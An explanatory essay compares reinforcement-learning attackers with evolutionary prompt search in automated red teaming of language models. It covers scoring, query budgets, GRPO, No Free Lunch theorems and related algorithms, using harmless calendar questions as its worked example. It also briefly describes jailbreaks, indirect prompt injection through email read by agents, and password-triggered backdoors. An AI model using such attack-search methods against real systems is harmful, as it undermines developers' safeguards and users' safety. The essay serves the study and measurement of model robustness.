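# When learned policies outperform evolutionary search in automated red teaming of language models

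## What are the two kinds of search, and what are they looking for?

Automated red teaming uses software to find inputs that make a language model fail. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. People used to do nearly all of this by hand, which limited the number and variety of failures they found. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) instead had one language model write half a million questions for another, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies as offensive.

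Most automated red teaming now uses one of two kinds of method. The first trains a language model to write attacks, using reinforcement learning to adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that later attacks succeed more often. The result is called a learned policy, because in reinforcement learning a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The second, evolutionary search, keeps a pool of candidate prompts, makes variants of the better ones and discards the worse ones, without any training.

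### Targets, judges and success rates

The target model is the language model under test, or an agent built on it, which is a model that can use tools such as email or a calendar. The judge decides whether a response counts as a failure. It can be a short program, a classifier, another language model or a person. *Red-Bandit* (2025) defines the task as finding the prompt p that maximises r(T(p)), where T(p) is the target's response to p and r is the judge's score. Many testers want a varied collection of failures rather than the single worst one, but the formula is a fair description of what most search programs compute.

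As a harmless example with invented numbers, suppose a tester wants questions that make a target model give a wrong year. The judge is a program that checks answers against a table of dates, including dates from old calendars. The target's replies vary from one run to the next, so the tester asks each question five times and uses the share of wrong answers as the question's score.

| | Question | Correct year | Wrong replies | Score |
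|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | In what year did the Berlin Wall fall? | 1989 | 0 of 5 | 0.0 |
| B | In what year did work on the Eiffel Tower begin? | 1887 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 |
| C | In what year did Russia adopt the Gregorian calendar? | 1918 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 |
| D | In what year did Isaac Newton die, by the English calendar of the time? | 1726 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |

Question D is hard because England began its year on 25 March in Newton's time. He died in what people now call March 1727, but for his contemporaries it was still 1726.

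The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the judge records a failure. Here the target failed in 6 of 20 attempts, an ASR of 30 percent per attempt. Three of the four questions produced at least one wrong answer, so the same results give an ASR of 75 percent per question. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that a published comparison of two attack methods, with ASRs of 0.89 and 0.31, had mixed two ways of counting in this way. For the higher figure, a harmful request counted as answered if the best of 392 responses passed the judge, while the lower figure allowed a single response. A request with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt has about a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

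The query budget is the number of calls to the target model that a search may make. The table above used 20. *SecPO* (2026) counts each test of one candidate against the target as one query, and counts calls to the attacker and the judge separately. Budgets vary widely. The evolutionary search in *SecPO* stops after 800 candidates, and *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) allows 2,000 evaluations per run. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) gives its trained attacker 260 queries for each pair of a user's task and an attacker's goal. GCG, a method that follows gradients inside the target, uses far more. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), it takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, about a quarter of a million in all, to optimise one short string.

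### What the searcher can observe

At minimum, a query tells the searcher whether the attack worked. This is roughly the situation in indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides an instruction in an email that an agent will later read, and may learn only whether the agent carried it out. A score provides more information because it ranks candidates. Shelar and Desell use a score between 0 and 1 from a moderation model that reads the target's response, and they reduce it by 15 percent if the response is a refusal. The response text shows how the target went wrong, or why it did not. Token probabilities, which the target assigns to each possible next piece of text, can reveal a near miss that the text doesn't show. For example, a target that answers "1726" to question D may have given "1727" a probability of 40 percent.

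Nasr and colleagues sort attackers by whether they can see everything inside the target, its output probabilities, or only its final output. Access matters a great deal for search because, they write, an evolutionary search that gets only a yes or no cannot measure progress and becomes essentially random. To address this, they had a second language model, the critic, read the target's output and grade each attempt from 1 to 10.

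More detailed feedback is not always more useful, though. Jailbreaks are attacks that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse, and a common way to score jailbreak prompts is by how probable they make a compliant opening. Chen and colleagues point out that this method works poorly for agents, where success means a specific tool call with the right parameters and general compliance does not guarantee one. A score can also be plainly misleading. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the trained attacker found that repeating a string many times made the target more likely to echo it, which raised the score but revealed nothing about the defence under test. Either kind of search can have this problem, because each optimises whatever the judge or critic rewards.

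### One generation of evolutionary search

Nasr and colleagues describe both families with the same four-step loop. The program proposes candidates, scores them against the target, selects the results worth learning from, and updates whatever it will use to make the next proposals. The families differ most in the update step.

An evolutionary search with questions A to D as its current pool first chooses parents from among them. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), one of the two early systems that set the pattern for language models, draws each parent with a probability proportional to e raised to its score. Under this rule, D has a 39 percent chance at each draw, B and C have about 22 percent each, and A, which never fooled the target, still has 18 percent. Weak candidates keep some chance of being chosen because they may contain something useful.

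Suppose the draw picks C and D. The mutator, the operator that turns existing candidates into new ones, makes two children. Mutation changes a single parent, so D might become "In what year did Charles I of England die, by the English calendar of the time?" The answer is 1648, though a modern book gives 1649. Crossover combines two parents. It takes the Russian setting from C and the phrase about the calendar from D to make "In what year did Peter the Great become tsar, by the Russian calendar of the time?" The answer is 7190, since Russia then counted years from the creation of the world. After ten more queries, the Charles question scores 0.6 and the Peter question scores 1.0.

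In the last step, survival, the program has room for four questions. It keeps the Peter question, the Charles question, D, and C, which it chooses over B by a coin toss, and deletes A and B. The search now stores only those four lines of text and their scores. The mutator is unchanged, and it will write about old calendars in the next generation only because the pool it reads from is full of them.

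Actual systems vary every part of this process. AutoDAN passes its best prompts to the next generation unchanged, swaps sentences between parents, and scores candidates by token probabilities, so it needs access to those probabilities. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), the other early system, borrows from fuzzing, the practice of feeding semi-random inputs to a program until it crashes. It needs only the target's text, and it adds a mutant to the pool only if the judge records a success. One of the rules that Yu and colleagues tried for choosing parents adds a bonus to a prompt's average reward if the search has seldom used it. They worried that the search would still keep returning to one early success and its descendants, so they built a variant based on tree search to spread its choices across more prompts. Nasr and colleagues keep prompts in an archive with slots by length and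 diversity, so that one kind of prompt cannot crowd out the rest.

The mutator has changed the most. Before language models, programs that evolved text or code mostly altered it at random, and a random edit usually breaks a sentence or a program. In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Lehman, Jain and colleagues replaced random edits with a language model trained on programmers' code changes. In one test, they planted up to five bugs in a short function and measured how often a single mutation fixed them all. With five bugs, none of 100,000 random mutations produced a working program, while the model could fix all five in one step. *Language Model Crossover* (2023) simplified the method further by putting several parents into a prompt, letting an ordinary model continue the text, and taking the offspring from its output.

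By 2026, language models were doing much of the search. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a language model diagnoses why earlier attempts failed, then revises and combines entries on a leaderboard. The paper describes this in evolutionary terms, with the leaderboard as the population and the ASR as the fitness. In *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), a coding agent rewrites whole attack programs, whereas earlier systems edited single prompts. Such searches use a good deal of learned skill, but they still count as evolutionary because that skill doesn't change during the run.

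### One step of GRPO

Perez and colleagues trained the first learned-policy attackers in 2022. They started with plain sampling, which drew offensive replies 3.7 percent of the time, and then applied reinforcement learning with the judge's verdict as the reward. The most aggressive version drew offensive replies to more than 40 percent of its questions, but 78 percent of all the questions it asked contained the same word. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model reduced the repetition but also lowered the success rate.

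They used an older algorithm. Many recent attackers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics problems. Its central idea is to judge each attempt against other attempts at the same task. Let the attacker model write four questions, and let them happen to be A to D. The advantage of question i is

advantage(i) = (reward(i) − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

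The four rewards are 0.0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.3. The differences from the mean are −0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and +0.5, and their squares average 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.3. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives question A an advantage of −1, B and C −0.33 each, and D +1.67.

The algorithm then changes the attacker's weights to make D more probable and the others less so, each in proportion to its advantage. Every token in a question receives that question's advantage. All four questions begin with "In what year did", and because the advantages sum to zero, their effects on the probabilities of those shared words largely cancel. The update therefore mostly raises the probability of words found only in D, such as "by the English calendar of the time". A clipping rule limits how far one step can move the probabilities, and most versions add a penalty like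 the one Perez and colleagues used.

After the update, the program can discard all four questions, because the attacker retains what it learned as slight changes to billions of weights (1.5 billion in the small model Chen and colleagues use). Its next four questions will be more likely to involve old calendars, even without seeing question D again. Over many steps and tasks, such changes can add up to a general skill that the attacker can apply to a task it has never met. A pool of prompts can also transfer to new tasks, but only as text that someone tries again or gives to a mutator.

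Dividing by the standard deviation gives a success more weight when successes are rare, as they often are in red teaming. With yes-or-no rewards and a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, a lone success has an advantage of about 7.9. If half the group succeeds, each success has an advantage of 1. Some variants from 2025 drop the division because it favours tasks where nearly all attempts come out alike. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that dropping it puts less weight on tasks with many failures and a few successes, which may be the most useful to learn from. If all attempts in a group score the same, the attacker learns nothing from them, with or without the division.

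GRPO does not specify what the attacker trains against. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the attacker can train against a frozen target, or attacker and target can take turns, each training for a number of steps while the other is frozen.

The two kinds of search seem to differ only in degree in how much they rely on handwritten prompts. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) write in *RedRFT*, a benchmark for trained attackers, that evolutionary methods depend heavily on good handwritten prompts and that trained attackers do without them. AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer do start from handwritten prompts, but Yu and colleagues report that their search still worked when every starting prompt had failed on its own. The trained attacker of Chen and colleagues also uses handwritten text, since it writes only the ending of an attack that opens with a fixed handwritten template.

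### Best-of-n sampling as the baseline

Either method has to beat best-of-n sampling, a simpler method that draws n attempts from an unchanged model and keeps the best. In the example, it would report question D and then draw the next four questions from the same model as before. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) calls these two rates ASR@1 and ASR@N, which usefully puts the number of attempts in the name.

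The baseline is surprisingly strong. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study and gave them, without any attack, to Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that study. The earlier study had recorded an ASR of 0.31 with one response per request. With 50 responses per request and very random sampling, at least one response passed the judge for 83 percent of requests. The best of the earlier study's 17 jailbreak methods had scored 0.88 under a slightly different judge, and most of the others had scored below 0.6.

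*DeepSeekMath* gives a similar reason for caution about trained models. On two sets of mathematics problems, GRPO raised the share of problems where the majority of K answers was right, but not the share where at least one of K was right. Training had made the model more reliable at what it could already do with enough tries. This result may not carry over to red teaming, but it is more worrying for a trained attacker because an attacker may need only one success.

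*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) observes that the n draws in best-of-n must be different attempts, which requires randomness either in how the attacker writes the prompt or in how the target or its defences respond. Fifty identical prompts to a target that always answers the same way count as one attempt. The paper recommends a one-line code check that counts the distinct responses for each test case, divides by n and reports the median.

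### Evolving prompts and evolving weights

The word "evolution" also appears in a different comparison. Evolution strategies are a way to train a model. They add small random changes to its weights, see which changed copies score well, and move the weights in that direction. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) sets the method beside GRPO and gives the update as

new weights = old weights + α × average of (Zᵢ × εᵢ)

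where εᵢ is the random change in copy i, α is the step size, and Zᵢ is the copy's reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. That is the arithmetic of the GRPO advantage. If four altered copies of an attacker each wrote one of the questions A to D, their Z values would be −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67 once more. The difference is in where the randomness enters. GRPO samples several texts from one set of weights, and evolution strategies sample several sets of weights.

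Evolution strategies produce a set of trained weights, as reinforcement learning does, so an attacker trained this way is a learned policy despite the name. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports that a population of 30 was enough to train models with billions of weights, and that the method beat reinforcement learning on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle that gives a reward only at the end. These results are evidence about how to train a model when rewards are sparse, but they don't directly show whether a tester should train an attacker or keep a pool of prompts for a fixed model to rewrite.

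## Could one search method be best for every target?

Without some assumption about the targets, no one can prove that reinforcement learning always beats evolutionary search, or the reverse. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) showed that all search methods, including picking candidates at random, perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. But the set of every possible problem is very strange, and real language models make up a tiny and unusual part of it.

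### The theorem

Let X be the set of prompts that a search may try and Y the set of scores that the judge may give, both finite. A target together with its judge is then a function f that assigns a score to each prompt. There are |Y|^|X| such functions, where |X| and |Y| are the sizes of the two sets. A search method a is a rule that looks at the prompts tried so far and their scores, and picks a prompt that it has not tried yet. After m queries it has seen a sequence of m scores, d. For any two methods a₁ and a₂, and for every m and d,

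Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where both sums run over all possible functions f. P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that method a sees exactly the scores d, in that order, in its first m queries to f. If the method and the target involve no chance, this probability is 0 or 1, and each sum simply counts the functions on which the method would see d.

Any measure of success computed from the observed scores, such as the best score so far or the number of queries before the first failure, therefore has the same average for both methods. Wolpert and Macready point out that hill climbing, which moves to better-scoring neighbours, does no better on average than hill descending, which moves to worse ones, even if the goal is to find the highest score.

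*When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (McDermott, 2019) repeats an explanation by Culberson that makes this less surprising. Drawing a function at random from all possible functions amounts to drawing a new random score each time the search tries a new prompt. The earlier scores then contain no information about the next one, so a method can't gain anything by using them.

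### A case with three prompts

With three prompts and a yes-or-no judge, there are 2³ = 8 possible targets. In the table, F marks a prompt that makes the target fail, and the last two columns show whether two queries are enough to find a failure.

| Prompts 1, 2, 3 | Prompts 1 and 2 | Testing 1, then 2 | Testing 1, then 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| – – – | alike | not found | not found |
| – – F | alike | not found | found |
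| F F – | alike | found | found |
| F F F | alike | found | found |
| F – – | different | found | found |
| F – F | different | found | found |
| – F – | different | found | not found |
| – F F | different | found | found |

Every search order finds a failure in 4 of the 8 targets with one query, 6 with two, and 7 with three. The remaining target has no failures.

Suppose that prompts 1 and 2 are paraphrases and always behave alike, which leaves only the top four rows. Testing 1 and then 3 finds a failure in three of the four targets, while testing 1 and then 2 finds one in only two, because the second query adds no information. In the bottom four rows, where the two prompts always behave differently, testing 1 and then 2 finds a failure in all four targets, while testing 1 and then 3 finds one in three. Each order therefore finds a failure in six of the eight targets overall.

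A method that adapts to earlier results can do better still. Suppose the tester wants as many failures as possible from two queries. A sensible rule is to test prompt 1, then its paraphrase if prompt 1 works or prompt 3 if it doesn't. Over the top four rows, this rule finds 5 failures, against 4 for either fixed order. Over all eight rows it finds 8, the same as every other method. Evolutionary search follows a similar rule when it makes variants of prompts that scored well and drops the others, so it relies on related prompts getting similar results.

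### Which sets of targets make all methods equal?

The same result holds for some smaller sets of functions. In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that, if every function in a set is equally likely, all methods perform equally on that set exactly when it is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling any function's scores among the prompts always gives another function in the set. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, summarises and extends this theorem.

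For example, the three targets with exactly one failure form a closed set, since shuffling only moves the failure. The four targets with paraphrases are not a closed set, because swapping the scores of prompts 2 and 3 turns F F – into F – F, which is not among the four. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) also studies restricted sets of yes-or-no functions on a tiny scale, and reports that groups of algorithms differ in efficiency on them.

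Igel and Toussaint then drop the assumption that all functions are equally likely. In their version, all methods perform equally if and only if functions that differ only in how the same scores are arranged are equally likely.

The failures of any model trained on human language are very unlikely to meet this condition. For example, one target might give out a customer's address whenever someone asks for it, in any of a hundred phrasings. Shuffling its scores might give a second target that refuses all those requests but reveals the address in response to a hundred unrelated prompts, such as a question about soup or a line of French verse. The theorem applies only if a tester is just as likely to meet the second target as the first.

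A target can refuse a request and then comply with a slightly reworded version, and many attacks depend on this. But the theorem needs exact equality, so it does not apply if paraphrases have even a weak tendency to behave alike. Igel and Toussaint prove a related result about steepness, the largest difference in score between neighbouring candidates. If every function in a set has a steepness smaller than the full range of scores found in the set, the set is not closed under permutation. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) gives a property of neighbours' scores under which local search can beat blind search.

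Igel and Toussaint also have a counting argument, which seems to me much weaker as evidence about real targets.

 

In the three-prompt case, only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of targets are closed under permutation, and the share falls extremely fast as prompts are added. But the set of real targets isn't drawn at random. McDermott repeats Whitley and Watson's reply that any particular set, including the one a tester cares about, would be vanishingly improbable if it were.

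Some targets do come close to meeting the condition. If a developer hides a backdoor that opens only to a random password, every password is equally likely and a wrong guess gives no hint. Igel and Toussaint give the expected number of queries before the first success, for any method that doesn't repeat itself, as

(|X| + 1) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of prompts that work, provided every arrangement of them is equally likely. With a million possible passwords and one that works, this is about 500,000 queries. If 1,000 of them work, it is about 1,000 queries. Training an attacker on failed guesses can't reduce either figure, and neither can breeding new guesses from old ones.

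The theorem also assumes that a search never repeats a query. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that methods which revisit candidates break the condition of closure under permutation. If the target always gives the same answer to the same prompt, repeats waste queries, and a method that makes many of them can be worse than random search on average. This is a risk for a trained attacker that has narrowed to a few prompts, though a program can avoid it by storing past results. Repeating a prompt can be useful when the target's answers vary, because it shows how reliably the prompt works.

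### Does it help to assume that targets are simple?

Most functions covered by the original theorem have no pattern, so the shortest way to describe such a function is to list its score for every prompt. Real targets are computer programs, and it seems reasonable to expect more of a pattern in their scores.

Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, give each function a probability proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the function, so each extra bit halves the probability. Under this assumption some search methods beat others, at least when the set of candidates is large enough. A failure at the first position in a list takes fewer bits to describe than one at an arbitrary position, which makes it more probable, so it helps to test easily described positions early.

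The gain is limited. Everitt and colleagues prove that the expected number of queries needed to find the best candidate still grows in proportion to the number of candidates, whatever the method. This is because some functions are simple to describe but hard to search, like the password example. Specifying which one of a million candidates works takes only about 20 bits, while describing a typical patternless yes-or-no function over them takes about a million. The assumption therefore gives these functions substantial weight, although their simplicity doesn't help find the answer.

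This limit has little practical force, as Everitt and colleagues stress. For a search program 100 bits long, the constant in their bound can be around 2^(−100), so with a million candidates the bound guarantees far less than one query. The more useful lesson is that a simple target can still be hard.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) responds to Lattimore and Hutter's related argument about machine learning. He objects that favouring short programs is itself an assumption about which problems occur, so a free lunch under that assumption is consistent with the theorem. This is correct, but it doesn't make the assumption a bad one. Everitt and colleagues defend it as a natural choice for anyone who believes a computer program generated the function.

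### What changes when the target is trained too?

Developers often use red teaming to choose or train a safer model. For this purpose, one method can be better than another even on average over all possible problems. Wolpert and Macready (2005) proved this in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* for self-play, where players train together to produce a champion, which is then judged by its worst result against any opponent.

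Their smallest example has two moves and two replies. In red-teaming terms, a developer must choose between two versions of a model, and an attacker has two attacks. Each pairing scores 1 if the model holds up and ½ if it doesn't, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of results. Suppose the developer has tried only the second attack, and version 1 scored ½ while version 2 scored 1. Version 1's worst score is then ½. Version 2's worst score is ½ or 1, depending on the untried attack, and averages ¾ over the remaining possibilities. The developer therefore does better on average by releasing version 2, without having to assume that some results are more likely than others.

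The original theorem doesn't apply because it covers only measures computed from scores the search has seen, and the champion's final score also depends on untested replies. Wolpert and Macready find that the advantage in this example is still ¼ when the opponent knows only some of the payoffs and so can't always pick the worst reply.

They also compare two ways to spend a limited number of tests: trying every reply to a single move, or trying one reply to each of many moves. In their model, with as many moves as replies and one test for each reply, concentrating the tests on one move is better on average at every size. As the numbers grow, the expected worst-case score from concentrating approaches 1.37 times what a player would get without testing, while spreading the tests gains almost nothing. A developer can't try every possible attack on a language model, so the concentrated method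 can't be applied directly. But the result suggests that a few attacks on each of many versions may reveal little about which version has the best worst case.

Service and Tauritz later gave another example of this kind of free lunch in *A No-free-lunch Framework for Coevolution*. None of these results favours a trained attacker over an evolutionary one. They concern how to choose a champion, whereas the original theorem applies to an attacker searching for failures in a frozen target. Wolpert and Macready note that no search method is better on average in typical models of biological coevolution either, where there is no champion to choose.

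### What the theorem means for choosing a search

Wolpert and Macready (1997) give a second formula that is more useful to a tester than the first. If P(f) is the probability of meeting target f, the probability that method a sees the scores d is

P(d | m, a) = Σ P(f) × P(d | f, m, a)

The first factor describes the targets and the second describes the method. A method does well if it gives good results on the functions that are likely to occur. Wolpert and Macready call such a method "aligned" with the problems.

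In the three-prompt example, let q be the probability that prompts 1 and 2 behave alike, and suppose the four targets within each half of the table are equally likely. Testing prompt 1 and then prompt 3 finds a failure with probability 0.75, whatever q is. Testing prompt 1 and then prompt 2 finds one with probability 1 − q/2, which is 0.6 when q is 0.8. The first order is better whenever q is above 0.5. A tester who has no idea whether q is above or below 0.5 has no reason to prefer either order.

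In red teaming, much of the match between method and target comes from pretraining. A language model that writes attacks was trained on human text, so it proposes prompts a person might write far more often than it proposes random strings. This builds in an assumption about where failures lie, which usually helps but can hurt if the target's worst failures come from strings no person would write. The same assumption is present when the model serves as a mutator, as the starting point for reinforcement learning, or as the source for best-of-n sampling, so even that last baseline is far from the random search in the theorem. If a trained attacker beats an evolutionary search that uses a weaker language model, the difference may come from the models rather than the kind of search.

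Evolutionary search also relies on the assumption that variants of a successful prompt will succeed more often than other prompts. With a learned policy, the assumption is that whatever its rewarded attempts had in common will earn rewards again, often on new tasks.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how explicit such assumptions need to be. Wolpert and Macready argue that structure in a problem justifies a particular method only if the structure is known and built into the method. McDermott replies that general-purpose methods are already specialised, since researchers have spent decades keeping the ones that worked and dropping the rest. Both positions seem right, because a method can fit real targets without anyone being able to say why, but then there is no proof that it will fit the next one.

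This matters for anyone who tunes an attacker on one benchmark and uses it on another. In Wolpert's example, Professor Smith's search algorithms have beaten Professor Jones's on most past problems. Across all possible worlds, betting on Smith for the next problem fails as often as it succeeds. Across those same worlds, choosing the attacker that did worst on the test targets would work as well as choosing the one that did best. People choose the best one because they expect new targets to resemble old ones. In red teaming this expectation is reasonable but not always safe, since developers train new models to resist the attacks that worked on earlier ones. Results from several kinds of target are a better guide than a high score on one.

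Methods with equal averages can also differ in ways that matter to a tester. Wolpert and Macready describe a possible case in which two methods have the same average, but one does much better on a few functions and slightly worse on many. A tester who fears missing a serious failure might reasonably prefer that method.

### Common misuses

The theorem rules out a method that beats random search on every possible function, and McDermott compares claims to have one with claims of perpetual motion. It does not show that a good general-purpose attacker is impossible, though some people read it that way. A method could still be best on every language model anyone will ever build, because it would do worse than others only on functions that no tester meets. A claim to have such a method would be extraordinary and would need extraordinary evidence, but the objection to it would have to come from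 experiments, not from the theorem.

A related mistake is to treat mixed results as confirmation of the theorem. McDermott cites a traffic-simulation study that compared algorithms in 42 experiments, found different winners and concluded that this proved the theorem. A handful of problems can't prove the theorem, which needs no experimental proof anyway. If GRPO wins on one target and evolutionary search on another, the likely explanation is the targets, the budgets or the settings.

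The theorem also does not cover comparisons between different sets of candidates. An attacker that is good at writing single prompts need not be bad at long conversations, because the two tasks have different search spaces. Good performance on one may even predict good performance on the other, though that would have to be shown separately. McDermott also criticizes papers that cite the theorem defensively, to suggest that a new method with unremarkable results must be the best for some problem.

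The fact that real problems are not uniformly distributed does not justify dismissing the theorem or assuming that one's favourite method is best. Wolpert calls the uniform distribution a tool for proving things about other distributions, not a description of the world. He also proves that no method comes out ahead when performance is averaged over all the distributions P(f) that a tester might face. To choose between a learned policy and an evolutionary search, the tester therefore needs to know what kind of structure language-model failures have, not just that they have some.

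## What changes when a search updates a distribution instead of a pool?

Evolutionary search stores what it has found as a list of candidates that scored well, while a learned policy stores it as a set of probabilities from which it draws new candidates. Estimation-of-distribution algorithms are useful for comparing the two because they come from research on evolutionary search but update a probability model and throw the candidates away. On strings of zeros and ones, they are simple enough for mathematicians to prove which kinds of problem favour them.

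Krejca and Witt (2018), in *Theory of Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms*, explain that a classical evolutionary algorithm evolves solutions, while an estimation-of-distribution algorithm evolves the procedure that generates them. Every estimation-of-distribution algorithm that theorists had analysed by 2018 discards all its candidates after each round, as GRPO can.

### The compact genetic algorithm

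The compact genetic algorithm (cGA), which Harik, Lobo and Goldberg published in 1999, is about the simplest method of this kind. To search strings of n bits, it stores one frequency for each position, which is the probability of drawing a 1 there. Every frequency starts at 0.5.

At each step the algorithm draws two strings and scores both. Wherever their bits differ, it moves the frequency by 1/K towards the bit of the higher-scoring string, and it leaves the other frequencies unchanged. Researchers call K the hypothetical population size, because the frequencies behave roughly like those in a pool of K strings that the program never has to store. Most versions also keep every frequency between 1/n and 1 − 1/n, so that no bit becomes permanently fixed.

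Here is one step on five bits, with K = 10 and a score equal to the number of ones. The search has been running for a while, so the frequencies have moved from their starting values.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency before | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Winner (score 3) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Loser (score 2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Winner minus loser | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
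| Frequency after | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The average number of ones in the next string rises from 3.1 to 3.2. Position 5 moved the wrong way because the winner happened to have a 0 there and won because of positions 1 and 4. GRPO has the same problem, since it also rewards tokens that contributed nothing to a successful attack. These mistakes tend to cancel out over many steps if the steps are small.

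### The same step as a policy gradient

The five frequencies are also a very small policy, and the two strings are a group of two attempts. If their rewards are r₁ and r₂, with r₁ the larger, the mean is halfway between them and the standard deviation is (r₁ − r₂)/2. The normalised advantages are therefore +1 and −1, whatever the size of the gap.

A policy gradient multiplies each advantage by the gradient of the log-probability of the attempt. For a bit x with frequency p, that gradient is

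x/p − (1 − x)/(1 − p) = (x − p) / (p(1 − p))

The *natural* gradient rescales this so that the length of a step measures how much the distribution changes, instead of how much the stored numbers change. For independent bits, this means multiplying by p(1 − p), which leaves x − p. Adding up the two attempts gives

(+1) × (winner − p) + (−1) × (loser − p) = winner − loser

With a step size of 1/K, this is exactly the cGA's rule. At position 1, the winner contributes 0.4 and the loser 0.6, for a total of +1. At position 5, they contribute −0.7 and −0.3, for a total of −1. At position 3, their contributions cancel.

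Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues (2011) derive this match from a general recipe in *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms*. They start with any family of probability distributions that depends smoothly on its parameters, replace the scores with rank-based values, and follow the natural gradient. With independent bits and two samples of opposite weight, the recipe gives the cGA. With bell-shaped distributions over real numbers, it gives versions of CMA-ES and natural evolution strategies, which are related to methods that train a model by perturbing its weights. Much of what people call evolution is therefore the same kind of computation as reinforcement learning, applied to a different family of distributions.

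### What the match leaves out

For red teaming, the most important difference between GRPO and the cGA is how they handle ties. GRPO learns nothing from a tie, but the cGA in its usual form still treats one of the two attempts as the winner and shifts its frequencies toward it. With a yes-or-no judge and an attack that almost never works, nearly every comparison is a tie, so the cGA's frequencies drift at random while GRPO's policy barely changes.

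GRPO limits its steps with a clipping rule, while the cGA uses a fixed step size and a floor and ceiling for each frequency. The cGA also has no counterpart to the KL penalty that keeps many GRPO attackers close to their starting model. The natural gradient accounts only for the change from one step to the next, so over many steps the cGA can move as far from its starting point as the floor and ceiling allow.

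GRPO normally follows the ordinary gradient on a network's weights, not the natural gradient. If a network set each bit through a logit (a number that the sigmoid function turns into a probability), an ordinary gradient step would move the bit's frequency p in proportion to p(1 − p). A frequency of 0.98 would move about a thirteenth as far as a frequency of 0.5, while the cGA moves both by 1/K. A policy trained with ordinary gradients is therefore slower to change a choice it already makes almost every time. With more than two attempts in a group, GRPO also uses the sizes of the rewards, while the recipe of Ollivier and colleagues uses only their order.

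The largest difference between the cGA and a language model is that the cGA samples each bit independently, which Krejca and Witt call a univariate model, while a language model chooses each token based on the task and the text it has written so far. Suppose that a two-bit attack works only as 00 or 11. Independent frequencies cannot produce both of these often without also producing 01 and 10. With both frequencies at 0.5, half of all draws fail. Multivariate algorithms store some of the dependencies between bits, so in this respect a language model is closer to them than to the cGA.

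### Crossing a valley

Theorists often test search methods on jump functions, which score strings of n zeros and ones. The score rises with the number of ones until only k zeros remain, then drops sharply and recovers only at the string of all ones, which scores highest. With n = 100 and k = 3, a string with 97 ones scores well, but strings with 98 or 99 ones score worse than nearly all others. A comparable case in red teaming would be an attack that needs three changes together, where making only one or two gets a worse response than making none.

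A standard mutation flips each bit of an n-bit string with probability 1/n. With n = 100, a search that keeps only good strings soon reaches 97 ones and must then flip exactly the three remaining zeros in one mutation. The chance of that is 0.01³ × 0.99⁹⁷, or about 1 in 2.7 million. In general, flipping the last k zeros together takes at least on the order of n^k evaluations, and for many standard algorithms a larger pool does not help.

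*A Tight Runtime Analysis for the cGA on Jump Functions* (Doerr, 2019) proves that, with a suitable K, the cGA very probably needs only order n log n evaluations if k is below (ln n)/20, the same order as it needs with no valley.

*The Runtime of the Compact Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (Doerr, 2020) explains the difference by how much the samples vary. Suppose that all 100 frequencies have reached 0.94, so that an average string has six zeros. Only about 5 percent of draws fall into the valley, so they seldom push the frequencies back, but the chance of drawing all ones is 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 490. Some samples therefore land beyond the valley while the average is still well short of its edge, so the distribution doesn't have to reach the edge and then jump. Raising the mutation rate doesn't have the same effect, because mutating a string with 97 ones and 3 zeros is far more likely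 to spoil a one than to repair a zero.

Those figures illustrate the mechanism, but the theorem doesn't apply to strings of 100 bits. The smallest real valley has k = 2, and (ln n)/20 exceeds 2 only when n is above e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷ bits. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 contains about 1,700 bits. The 2020 paper has a stricter condition, that k be at most (ln n)/20 − 1, which for k = 2 means at least e⁶⁰ bits. Doerr notes that he didn't try to optimise the constants, so the advantage may well begin at much smaller n, but his proof is about growth rates. An older theorem by Hasenöhrl and Sutton allows wider valleys, though its best guarantee is slightly worse than n⁵ evaluations, and Doerr questions several steps of its proof.

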